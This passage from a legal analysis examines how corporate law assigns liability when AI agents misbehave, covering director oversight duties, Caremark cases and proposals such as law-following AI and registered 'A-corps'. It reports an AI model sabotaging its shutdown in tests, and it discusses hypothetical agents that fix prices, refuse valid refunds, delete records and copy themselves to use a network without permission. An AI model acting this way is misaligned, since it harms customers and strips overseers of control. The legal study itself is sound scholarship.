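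In 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that a new game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, worried that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague, Maria Park, warned him that if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the money and could face a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He set up a task force at ChatGPT's suggestion, and later got a strategy from the chatbot in case the two sides could not reach a deal. The strategy included locking down the studio's access to its publishing platform and preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of the recommendations and dismissed all three leaders in July 2025.

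Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract and that the reasons it gave at trial for the dismissals were pretexts. She reinstated Gill, gave the studio more time to earn the extra payment, and left any damages for a later phase. The claims were for breach of contract, and no Krafton shareholder was suing Kim for carelessness, so the ruling does not determine how much a director may rely on a chatbot.

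The Krafton case shows how a judge may use conversations with an AI tool. The ChatGPT strategy was evidence of what Kim wanted to achieve, and the plan was still Krafton's even though software had drafted it. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant logs. In a shareholder suit, similar records could help to prove bad faith and so rebut the business judgment presumption. Goodwin warns directors that an AI tool may keep every query they enter and that a claimant may be able to obtain those records. Park and ChatGPT had both given Kim an answer he did not like and he went ahead anyway, so the case was not really one of blind trust in AI.

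### Handing a decision to AI

The Delaware Code sets some limits on delegation. The board must manage the company or direct its management, and every director must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot be a director. A company's certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to someone else, but the Code's wording is again "person or persons".

Boards have always delegated less important decisions. The board of a large retailer doesn't set the price of shampoo, so having software set it takes no decision away from the directors. But if a board resolved to accept whatever an AI system recommended about a merger, the directors would be making one of the company's largest decisions without informing themselves about it, which was the fault in *Van Gorkom*.

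For cases between these extremes, Petrin draws on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's assessment when sentencing a defendant, provided that it remained advisory, that there were adequate safeguards and that a human judge made the final decision. Petrin infers that directors may consider AI output in high-stakes decisions but should not follow it mechanically. The comparison is useful but loose, because a defendant facing prison has a much stronger claim to a human decision than a shareholder, who invested knowing that the company would take risks.

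Petrin contrasts *Loomis* with *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 ruling about AI hiring software. The court in *Mobley* was concerned with allegedly discriminatory results and the process behind them, and did not object to delegation itself. Under that approach, a board could delegate even a core function as long as the results were lawful. Petrin notes that the ruling rested on anti-discrimination statutes and may not apply more widely.

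### Whether deference requires human judgment

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that AI weakens the reasons for the business judgment rule even where the rule stays the same. Courts defer to directors because the decisions are their own and because they know more about the business than a judge does. Both reasons lose force if a decision comes from an opaque system that the directors neither understand nor question. Montagnani and Passador conclude that deference is justified only where AI mediates human judgment and does not replace it, because the rule otherwise risks protecting directors who have abdicated their discretion.

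One proposal is that courts should examine how a board used an AI system rather than assess the system's technical merits. A court would ask whether the board kept records of its discussion, had a procedure for dealing with strange outputs, and noted any disagreement with the system's recommendations. The proposal draws on cases such as *Del Monte* (2011), in which a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. An AI tool may have a similar problem if its vendor's commercial interests differ from the company's.

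The EU's AI Act matters to their argument because it requires human oversight, documentation and risk assessment for high-risk systems. They expect it to influence what courts regard as good oversight, although it does not regulate boards directly. They also worry that companies will respond with paperwork, and that a board could keep a perfect audit trail of recommendations that nobody thought about.

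Their test works well for AI in the boardroom, but it is harder to apply to an agent deployed in the business. The retailer's agent is meant to replace a pricing manager's judgment about prices, while the board decided whether to deploy the agent and on what terms. If courts applied the test to every price, hardly any deployment would pass. It makes more sense to apply it to the board's decision.

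Other writers worry about directors who use AI too little. Petrin reasons that directors must consider the information reasonably available to them and that standards of care change with business practice, so a director who ignores AI may fall short of the standard once its use is commonplace and clearly improves results. He thinks this could happen first in risk management and compliance. Montagnani and Passador accept that failing to adopt AI may become a breach. This is compatible with concern about overreliance, because a board could err either by ignoring a good tool or by following it without thought.

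A claim for failing to use AI would still be difficult to win in Delaware. If a board considered a compliance tool and honestly decided against it, the business judgment rule protects that decision. A shareholder would have a better chance against a board that never considered the matter, but that would be an oversight claim. Boardroom use of AI is also not yet common. In research cited by AICD, 86 per cent of Canadian directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy discussions.

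The deeper disagreement is about why human judgment matters. If courts defer to directors because they usually decide better than judges, then an AI system that decided better than directors would weaken the case for requiring a human decision. Petrin suggests that the wisdom of having a human "decider" may eventually become questionable, and would then judge managers mainly on the systems and controls they set up. If human judgment matters because someone must be accountable for the decision, better AI makes no difference. Accountability seems the sounder reason for now, because a director, unlike an AI system, can be sued or removed. But this reason is weaker when an exculpation clause spares the director from damages, since the director is then less accountable.

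### What the retailer's directors could defend

The business judgment rule would probably protect the decision to put the agent in charge of prices and refunds, even though it turned out badly. The directors would need to have acted honestly and learned something about the agent first, such as how it performed in tests and whether it could contact competitors. If they approved it after a ten-minute sales presentation, a shareholder might prove gross negligence. An exculpation clause would then protect the directors from damages, but in a derivative suit it would not protect the chief executive who recommended the purchase.

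The instruction to maximise margin and a decision to stop reviewing refused refunds because the reviews cost too much are also business judgments. Directors who honestly misjudged how often the agent would refuse valid claims would keep the rule's protection. They would lose it if they knew that the agent was refusing refunds the retailer owed and stopped the reviews so that this could continue.

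The presumption would not protect a director who concealed a conflict of interest, for example by hiding ownership of shares in the agent's developer while pressing the board to buy the agent. An exculpation clause cannot cover such disloyalty. The director could have avoided much of the risk by disclosing the shares and leaving the decision to colleagues with no stake in the purchase, as the Delaware Code allows.

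The rule does not protect directors who discover the price floor and keep it because profits are up. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business, so directors cannot defend a deliberate breach of antitrust law as a business judgment, even if they carefully weighed the likely fine against the extra profit. An exculpation clause would not help them either, because it cannot cover a knowing violation of the law.

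## Directors' and officers' duty of oversight

A board will never discuss most of what an AI agent does, such as what the retailer's agent emails to competitors. In Delaware, a claim that directors failed to supervise the agent relies on the duty of oversight. Shareholders usually bring it as a derivative suit, so any money they win goes to the company, not to the customers who overpaid.

### Two ways to breach the duty

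The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty. Caremark International was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for not noticing. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the suit, partly because it thought the claim was weak. But it also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about the company's compliance with the law reaches them.

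The Delaware Supreme Court adopted its test for breach of directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or ignore its warnings. Either way, a shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank in *Stone*, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders could not point to a warning the board had ignored.

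*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Exculpation clauses do not cover disloyalty, so directors who lose an oversight case may have to pay damages themselves.

Law professor Pierluigi Matera applies the duty to AI in *From Red Flags to Black Boxes*. In a summary, *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), Matera argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. Directors need to know where the company relies on AI to manage serious risks, make a particular manager responsible for each such system, get regular reports on it, and give staff a way to raise problems.

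No regulation specifies how much oversight of AI agents is enough. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) contrasts AI with financial reporting, where listed companies must have an audit committee with a charter and independent members. A board that follows those rules can be fairly sure it has not utterly failed to oversee financial reporting. The law firm thinks even well-run companies may lack the minimum reporting system for AI. That seems too pessimistic for a company whose audit committee already hears about all kinds of legal problems, since it could hear about an AI agent's misconduct in the same way and inform the board.

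### When an agent's work is central to the business

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier to bring a Caremark claim that a board had no oversight system. A listeria outbreak at the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had killed three people. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit because it found that they were only questioning how well the company's controls had worked. According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the Supreme Court reversed unanimously because the facts alleged suggested that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the court still called Caremark possibly the hardest theory in corporation law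 to win on.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and did not act after the first crash. Zurn let the claim proceed, and the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025).

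Courts have not given a clear test for which risks are "mission critical". The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* infers from the cases that the label mostly fits legal duties at the core of a company's business, whose breach could stop the company from operating. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, would ask whether the AI system materially affects a mission critical risk. Screening for money laundering is central to a bank, for example, and content moderation to a social media platform. The same AI product could therefore need the board's attention at one company but not at another.

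Setting prices is central to a retailer's business. But the Blue Bell and Boeing cases concerned safety rules specific to the company's industry, while antitrust law applies to every company. It is therefore unclear whether a court would treat the price floor as a mission-critical failure. The case would be much clearer for a grocer whose AI agent controls the temperature of its meat storage.

The Safra Center suggests that even routine uses of AI could support a claim if they cause foreseeable harm. This is hard to reconcile with *Stone*, because directors who did not foresee a harm cannot have consciously ignored it, even if they were careless.

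### Why most claims fail

Many oversight claims fail before anyone testifies. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first ask the board to bring it, or show that asking would be pointless. To show this in the Boeing case, shareholders had to allege facts indicating that most directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Shareholders usually have to find such facts in board minutes and other company records.

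A second Boeing case shows how hard this is when a board has been paying attention. After the crashes, Boeing created a board safety committee, and managers began presenting safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 over Portland, Oregon. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair without recording the work, and had not put them back. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of warnings about inexperienced workers, suppliers and quality control.

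Zurn dismissed the Boeing suit on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, report that 95 pages of the complaint recounted routine reports to the board over three years. Zurn thought the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the ruling as narrower than other recent decisions.

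The ruling should reassure boards that deploy AI agents, because agents can produce far more records than factory workers. A board might receive a monthly report summarising thousands of errors. On Zurn's reasoning, shareholders cannot pick one of those errors after a disaster and call it a warning that the directors ignored. If courts allowed that, directors would be safer asking for fewer reports.

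Some oversight claims survive motions to dismiss. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let one proceed against directors and a chief executive over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). Claims against directors and officers of Teligent also survived. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that the company itself brought the claims after its bankruptcy, so the rule about first asking the board to sue did not apply and the standard for the complaint was easier to meet.

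Trials are even rarer. A suit against Meta's directors reached trial in July 2025 but settled before any ruling, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that this left the limits of liability unclear. The Blue Bell case had a full trial in early 2026. In *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected the directors to win, although their testimony about how the company reported and monitored warnings had surprised the court.

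### Broken laws and bad luck

Courts are much more willing to let a claim proceed when the company broke the law than when a business risk turned out badly. The business judgment rule protects directors who take risks, but not those who choose to break the law.

Up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which hackers had hidden malicious code. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the committees responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for about two years. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for a company that provides online services, but it dismissed the suit in 2022 because SolarWinds had not broken any law by being hacked and poor supervision did not amount to bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision.

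Sidley Austin (2026) described another oversight claim that failed because it concerned an investment that went wrong through outsiders' alleged misconduct. The court in the SolarWinds case left open whether an extreme failure to manage a business risk could ever support an oversight claim.

An AI agent's deletion of the retailer's stock records would therefore be a poor basis for an oversight claim, however much money the retailer lost. The price floor would be a better basis, because price-fixing is a crime. The strength of a claim over refused refunds would depend on why the retailer owed them. If it owed them only under its own returns policy, the agent has caused a breach of contract, which a company may sometimes choose to commit and pay for. If a statute required them, or the agent misled customers about their rights, the retailer has broken the law.

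The responsibility gap could also protect directors. Suppose a court held that the retailer had not agreed to fix prices, because no person there had agreed to anything. The company would then have broken no law, so its directors could not have overlooked a violation, and the price floor would look more like a business risk. Petrin makes the related point that if managers could hardly have anticipated the harm, it is harder to show that the company was at fault or that the managers breached their own duties.

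### What counts as a warning

Delaware's courts describe a red flag as something "waved in one's face" or visible to a careful observer. AI agents make routine mistakes, so a report that an agent made some errors last month will rarely count as a red flag. An increase in errors might, especially if the board had already set an acceptable error rate. The kind of error matters too. A retailer can expect its agent to misquote a few prices, but a single email proposing a price floor to a competitor should be enough to make a director act.

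Many companies use AI systems to detect misconduct and filter complaints, so software increasingly determines what reaches the board. Matera argues that a board cannot consciously ignore a signal that never appeared, and that a model's failure to detect a problem is therefore not evidence of bad faith. This is a sound reading of the cases, but it has the awkward result that directors can be liable for ignoring fewer warnings when their monitoring system detects less.

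Matera would treat signs that the monitor itself is failing as "second-order red flags". The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another of Matera's summaries, gives examples such as a falling number of alerts, or a gap between what the system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers are saying. Suppose the retailer's monitoring software finds every month that 1% of refund refusals were wrong, while complaints about refusals triple. Even if the directors could not tell which figure was right, they would know that the mismatch needed explaining. If they kept relying on the software without asking why, a court could infer that they did not want to know.

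No court has tested this idea, and one of the precedents cited for it is weak. Matera describes liability in *Stone* as based on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the directors in that case won. The idea is still consistent with the rule in *Stone*, because evidence that a reporting system has stopped working is as much a warning as any report it produces.

### Lawsuits and incidents at other companies

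In 2026 an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms that had led the plaintiff to self-harm. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, then asked how the boards of Meta and Alphabet, YouTube's parent, would respond, and observed that directors cannot ignore warnings about harm their companies cause. Petrin agrees, and thinks directors would struggle to defend doing nothing about harms that have already led to successful lawsuits.

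The argument is convincing for those two boards, since the verdict was about their own products, but it is weaker for other boards. In the 2026 Boeing case, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) explains, the court required a red flag to be "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that followed, and warnings of a general risk were not enough. Even some of Boeing's own manufacturing problems were too remote from the missing bolts to count. A lawsuit about another company's AI agent would usually be more remote than that.

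News about another company can still change what a board knows about its own. If a retailer's directors learned that another retailer's pricing agent had colluded with competitors, and that their own company used the same product with the same settings and access to email, they would have good reason to check their agent's messages. The ruling against Air Canada gives directors much less reason to investigate. It might help a customer prove that a retailer was careless, but it is not evidence that the retailer's own agent is misleading anyone.

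### Officers

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources for ignoring signs of sexual harassment at the company, and the court refused to dismiss the claim. An officer's duty covers only the officer's own area of responsibility and, like directors, officers breach it only if they act in bad faith.

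The extension of the duty of oversight to officers may matter more for AI agents than the cases about boards, since officers are closer to the systems and see problems earlier. Matthew Gaske wrote a 2024 article in the *Tennessee Law Review* about officers' duty to monitor generative AI. Matera thinks officers must make sure warnings are reported upward, but do not have to guarantee that the technology works. In Meson's view, a general counsel cannot meet the duty by approving the contract with an AI vendor and then ignoring what the product does.

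It may be unclear which officer's area an AI agent falls within. The retailer's agent sets prices, answers customers and runs on systems that the technology department maintains, so three officers could each assume that another was watching it. If none of them saw the emails, they did not act in bad faith. A board could prevent this confusion by making one officer responsible for the agent.

### Lawsuits over AI so far

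Meson argues that a decision to deploy AI is already "a Caremark event", and that directors may be personally exposed before the company switches the system on. No court has gone that far. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of 14 May 2026.

The closest case concerns how the software company Adobe built its AI models. On 24 April 2026 a union pension fund brought a derivative suit against current and former Adobe directors and officers in a federal court in California. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) reports the allegation that the defendants knowingly let Adobe train its models on pirated books, which led authors and other copyright holders to sue the company. When the article appeared, the suit was at its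 earliest stage and the defendants seemed certain to seek dismissal.

The fund's theory is relatively promising because it alleges that Adobe's leaders knew of and approved a breach of copyright law. If the fund can support that allegation, it will not have to argue about whether they missed a warning. For the same reason, the case may reveal little about directors whose AI agent did something nobody had approved.

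Many companies have adopted AI faster than rules for governing it. Akin Gump cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of responding companies had used AI in at least one part of their business. Meson cites IBM research in which 63% of organisations had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. These figures describe companies rather than boards, and they do not show that any director acted in bad faith. A company may have a working compliance department without an AI policy, or adopt a policy and never tell its board what its agents do.

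Investors may soon learn more about how boards oversee AI. In December 2025 a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission on behalf of investors recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, if they do. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, asks for similar disclosure. Requiring disclosure would give companies a reason to establish board oversight of AI if they had none.

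### Executives who did not know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is a much harsher form of personal liability. It is the legal basis for the rare convictions of officials who neither took part in a crime nor knew about it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. Prosecutors did not have to show that he knew about the shipments, only that he had a responsible share in them. *United States v. Park* (1975) arose after inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. John Park, its president, said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction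 because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. Park was fined $250, but later penalties have been heavier. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg producer after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

An executive has a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation. This defence would seldom help someone whose company had deployed an AI agent. If the grocer's agent let the meat stores grow too warm, a president who could have ordered staff to check the thermometers or switch off the agent would not have been powerless, even if they argued that nobody could have predicted the failure.

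The doctrine would give executives a strong reason to supervise AI agents, because ignorance would no longer be a defense. It would also allow courts to convict people who had been only slightly careless, or not careless at all. Courts have accepted such convictions mainly under laws that protect the public from dangers such as unsafe food, where the penalties are usually light. Price-fixing can bring up to ten years in prison, so extending the doctrine to the retailer's price floor would be much harder to justify.

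### Whether personal fault will still matter

According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), virtually every corporate fiasco now leads to an oversight suit. In *Oversizing Caremark* (2025), Yehonatan Shiman examines every Delaware oversight case since 1996, finds that courts rarely impose liability, and concludes that the doctrine's supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Shiman objects that the doctrine's reputation has outgrown the law, not that directors now face too much liability.

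This is a better guide than Meson's warning to what will probably happen to directors whose AI agents misbehave. Meson is right that the duty covers AI, as it covers any serious legal risk, but few directors will lose a case over it unless they knew of a problem and did nothing about it. Still, Shiman accepts that the duty's reputation has changed how boards behave, and Boeing's board reorganised its oversight of safety after the crashes, partly because of settlements with shareholders. If directors overestimate their risk, they may supervise AI agents more carefully than the law requires.

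Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter less as the law comes to judge them mainly on their systems and controls. He suggests that their personal liability may eventually become almost irrelevant.

The first half of that forecast already describes directors' position fairly well. *Marchand* and both Boeing cases were about whether a board had a working oversight system, and hardly about any particular decision it made. The second half would be a real change, and it has a drawback. A director who reads that the agent is emailing competitors can stop it that afternoon, and personal liability gives them a reason to do so even while the price floor is making the company money.

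## The view that AI agents should bear legal duties themselves

A director can stop the retailer's agent from fixing prices only after finding out about it, whereas the agent could simply refuse to send the first email. The fourth view would therefore place legal duties on the AI agent as well as on the people and companies around it. Its supporters have made three quite different proposals:

- AI agents have a duty to obey the law but do not become legal persons.
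- AI agents act through registered companies, which have human owners and their own money to pay claims.
- An AI agent becomes a legal person, which can own property and appear in court as a defendant.

### A duty to obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to design AI agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The law would treat such an agent as a "legal actor", which can take actions of its own and owes duties but need not have rights. The law already gives children rights but fewer duties than adults. Slavery is the only historical example O'Keefe and colleagues give of duties without rights. They reject it as a model, and wonder whether society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

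*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. In the 1909 rebate case, the jury convicted the assistant traffic manager as well as the railroad. If a company replaces such a manager with software that owes no duties, only the company has a duty to obey the law.

One objection is that AI agents are tools, and people don't impose legal duties on tools such as knives. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, AI systems could already reason about legal texts with some reliability.

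*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a similar idea without proposing a new duty. In its example, a start-up's founder sets three AI agents to research the market, design a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors, then lets them work on their own. The agents might breach websites' terms of service, infringe patents or mislead the investors. Kolt argues that their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. California's and New York's statutes on advanced AI similarly refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

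The duty itself would not compensate anyone. Customers would still claim from the retailer under existing law, which O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep. The proposal would require developers and deployers to make sure that their agents follow the law, so penalties would need to deter those firms, not the agents. The law already enforces some design rules this way, for example by penalising the owners of buildings that disabled people cannot enter.

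A court would need evidence of what the agent did and, for many offences, of something equivalent to a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several sources:

- Information that someone gave the agent for the task could count as something it knew.
- Its instructions, and the way its developer trained it, could show what it was trying to achieve.
- Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which a court could read much like a person's written explanation.
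- Research into the inner workings of models may eventually show whether an agent foresaw a result and counted it as a reason to act.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating innocent-looking reasoning as proof of innocence. They also suggest avoiding this problem with a separate code of offences for AI agents. An agent might violate the code by making a false statement to obtain property, if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected it to cause harm.

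In the price floor example, the proposal would make the agent's offer to the rival unlawful even if no person at the retailer intended an agreement. Rules that attribute a person's intent to the company do not cover this situation, because there may be no guilty mind to attribute. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes the typical case as one in which an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command, so holding the person who gave the command fully responsible would be unjust. The duty could also matter in a suit against the retailer's directors, since a report of the emails would then be a report of a legal violation and not just of a business risk. To convict the retailer, a prosecutor would still need a further rule, such as an offence of deploying an agent that was not built to follow the law.

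The refunds are less certain. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise the core of criminal law. An agent built to obey that law might refuse to deceive customers about their rights but still break the retailer's returns policy, because a breach of contract is not usually a crime.

It is also unclear whether a shop's pricing agent would count as high-stakes. Some of the more than forty scholars and researchers at the workshop thought that rules adapted from respondeat superior could give private companies enough incentive to control their agents. Others doubted this because companies insure themselves against claims, and liability makes insured companies more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or help reduce it. Insurers do not seem to have managed this in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human staff, so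 the case for the duty is stronger for governments than for retailers.

Even an agent that perfectly obeyed the law could do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a shopkeeper may lawfully match a rival's prices, but thousands of agents doing so every minute might keep prices high without any agreement. The paper also suggests designing agents to accept the law as a standard for their conduct, rather than merely to avoid penalties. An agent that only avoided penalties might look for the interpretation of antitrust law that allowed the most profit.

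### A registered company for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with the problem of identifying which AI system did something. In its hypothetical case, a user accepts an AI app's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection or for whom.

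They divide the problem in two. Thin identity means connecting each action by an AI system to a human responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity means separating AI agents from one another according to their goals, so that a penalty affects whatever misbehaved. To show why thick identity matters, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. An AI agent that can copy itself presents the same problem on a larger scale.

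The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It could contain a single agent or a swarm. A managing agent would hold a master digital key and could give other agents limited powers, such as spending up to $100. Banks and trading partners would check each action against a public register. The law would treat any action signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own, so the company could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority.

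A court would therefore need the signature and the register, but not the number of agents involved. This closes a gap in attribution to the company, because attribution is of little use to a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. It would add less for the retailer's customers, who already know which company they bought from.

In earlier work on agency law, Kolt doubted that fines could deter software that does not value money. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so it has reason to avoid losing them. The managing agent would also have reason to give wide powers only to agents that shared its goals, since any other agent might waste the A-corp's money or expose it to claims. A-corps whose managing agents chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would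 come to behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

Their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, offers some support for the idea that penalties can influence an agent's choices. The larger claim, that groups of agents would organise themselves into consistent units, is a prediction from economic theory that nobody has tested on real A-corps. Deterrence would also depend on the size and likelihood of the penalty, as it does with human managers, because an agent might still fix prices if it expected to gain more than it would lose.

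### Why the owners' liability would be limited

An A-corp would pay claims from its own assets, and its human owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues accept this limit partly because they think it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that existing law would reach many owners who could have prevented the harm. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing, or carelessly created a harmful AI system, would still be liable for their own conduct. Courts could also "pierce the veil", making owners pay the A-corp's debts, if they had given it too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide fraud. If nobody had a practical way to prevent the harm, Arbel and colleagues think making the owner pay would deter nothing and might be unfair.

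That leaves out Lior's point that a company has less reason to limit its use of an agent if it does not bear the whole loss. The limit on liability also does not help the victim. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

Roman law tied the limit on a master's liability to how much authority the slave had received. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. Slaves were not legal persons, but they could do business with the fund. If a slave acted on the master's direct orders, the master was liable in full. If the deal related only to managing the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. The analogy concerns how debts are allocated and is not a defence of slavery.

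Under the Roman model, a retailer that ordered its agent to refuse valid refunds would be liable for the full amount of the refunds. If the agent had invented the policy while managing its own budget, customers could claim no more than the budget contained. They would be worse off than if a human clerk had invented the same policy, because respondeat superior has no such limit.

An A-corp could produce a similar result for the price floor. Suppose the retailer puts $100,000 into an A-corp that runs its pricing, and the floor costs customers $5 million. The A-corp could pay only a small part of their losses, while most of the extra margin would have gone to the retailer. Customers could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, but they would have to show that the A-corp had too little money for its work or that the retailer had abused it. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance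 would make recovery less uncertain. If the retailer was the seller, customers could still rely on its own promises for refunds.

The scheme would help a prosecutor somewhat. Because A-corps can make contracts, it would be easier to argue that two of them had agreed on a price than that two tools had. The signatures would show which credentials authorised the emails, but would not by themselves prove intent.

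Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the agent's could also take out all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close the company. This would leave victims with less and give the agent less reason to protect the assets, although the law can reverse some transfers that owners make to avoid creditors.

Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian cannot check an AI-driven vehicle's credentials before being hit by it, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to register, and businesses to verify them. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running companies because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues think a public record of the owners would make such crime easier to trace.

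### Legal personality and punishment

An A-corp is a legal person, but the agents inside it are not. If an agent had full legal personality, it could itself be a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang explain that US law currently treats an AI system as property, which cannot sue or be sued.

If the agent were a legal person, it would have to pay for its own wrongs, but if it had no assets, the retailer's customers could not collect on a judgment against it. The retailer could also argue that a separate person had refused the refunds and fixed the prices. The tribunal in *Moffatt* called a similar argument remarkable.

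O'Keefe and colleagues reject the charge that giving duties to AI agents lets companies escape responsibility. They say this approach correctly describes developers and users as creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that the law should hold both to duties suited to that activity. This is a good answer for their own proposal, which does not reduce the company's liability. It is a weaker defence of full legal personality, because one legal person does not normally owe another's debts. A legislature could keep the company liable for everything the agent did, but customers would then gain little from the agent's new status.

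Courts can reach the money an agent controls without making the agent a legal person. If the retailer gives its agent a payment account, the money still belongs to the retailer, and customers who win a judgment against the retailer can collect from that account. If the ownership of an asset is in doubt, a court can sometimes hear a case *in rem*, meaning against the asset itself, and its judgment binds everyone with an interest in the asset.

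In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider whether to punish an AI system that does something that would be a crime for a person, such as buying illegal drugs, when nobody can identify a criminal behind it. They argue that punishing the system would be coherent in theory, since the law already punishes companies and sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Punishment might also deter others and express society's condemnation. But they conclude that it is not justified, because it could have drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people and companies, possibly with wider civil liability.

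It is also unclear what a court would be punishing, since the retailer could delete the agent and then start an identical copy. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Deleting one of many copies may therefore be a weak penalty. The tests measured resistance to shutdown in an artificial setting and do not show that the threat of deletion would stop a model from breaking the law.

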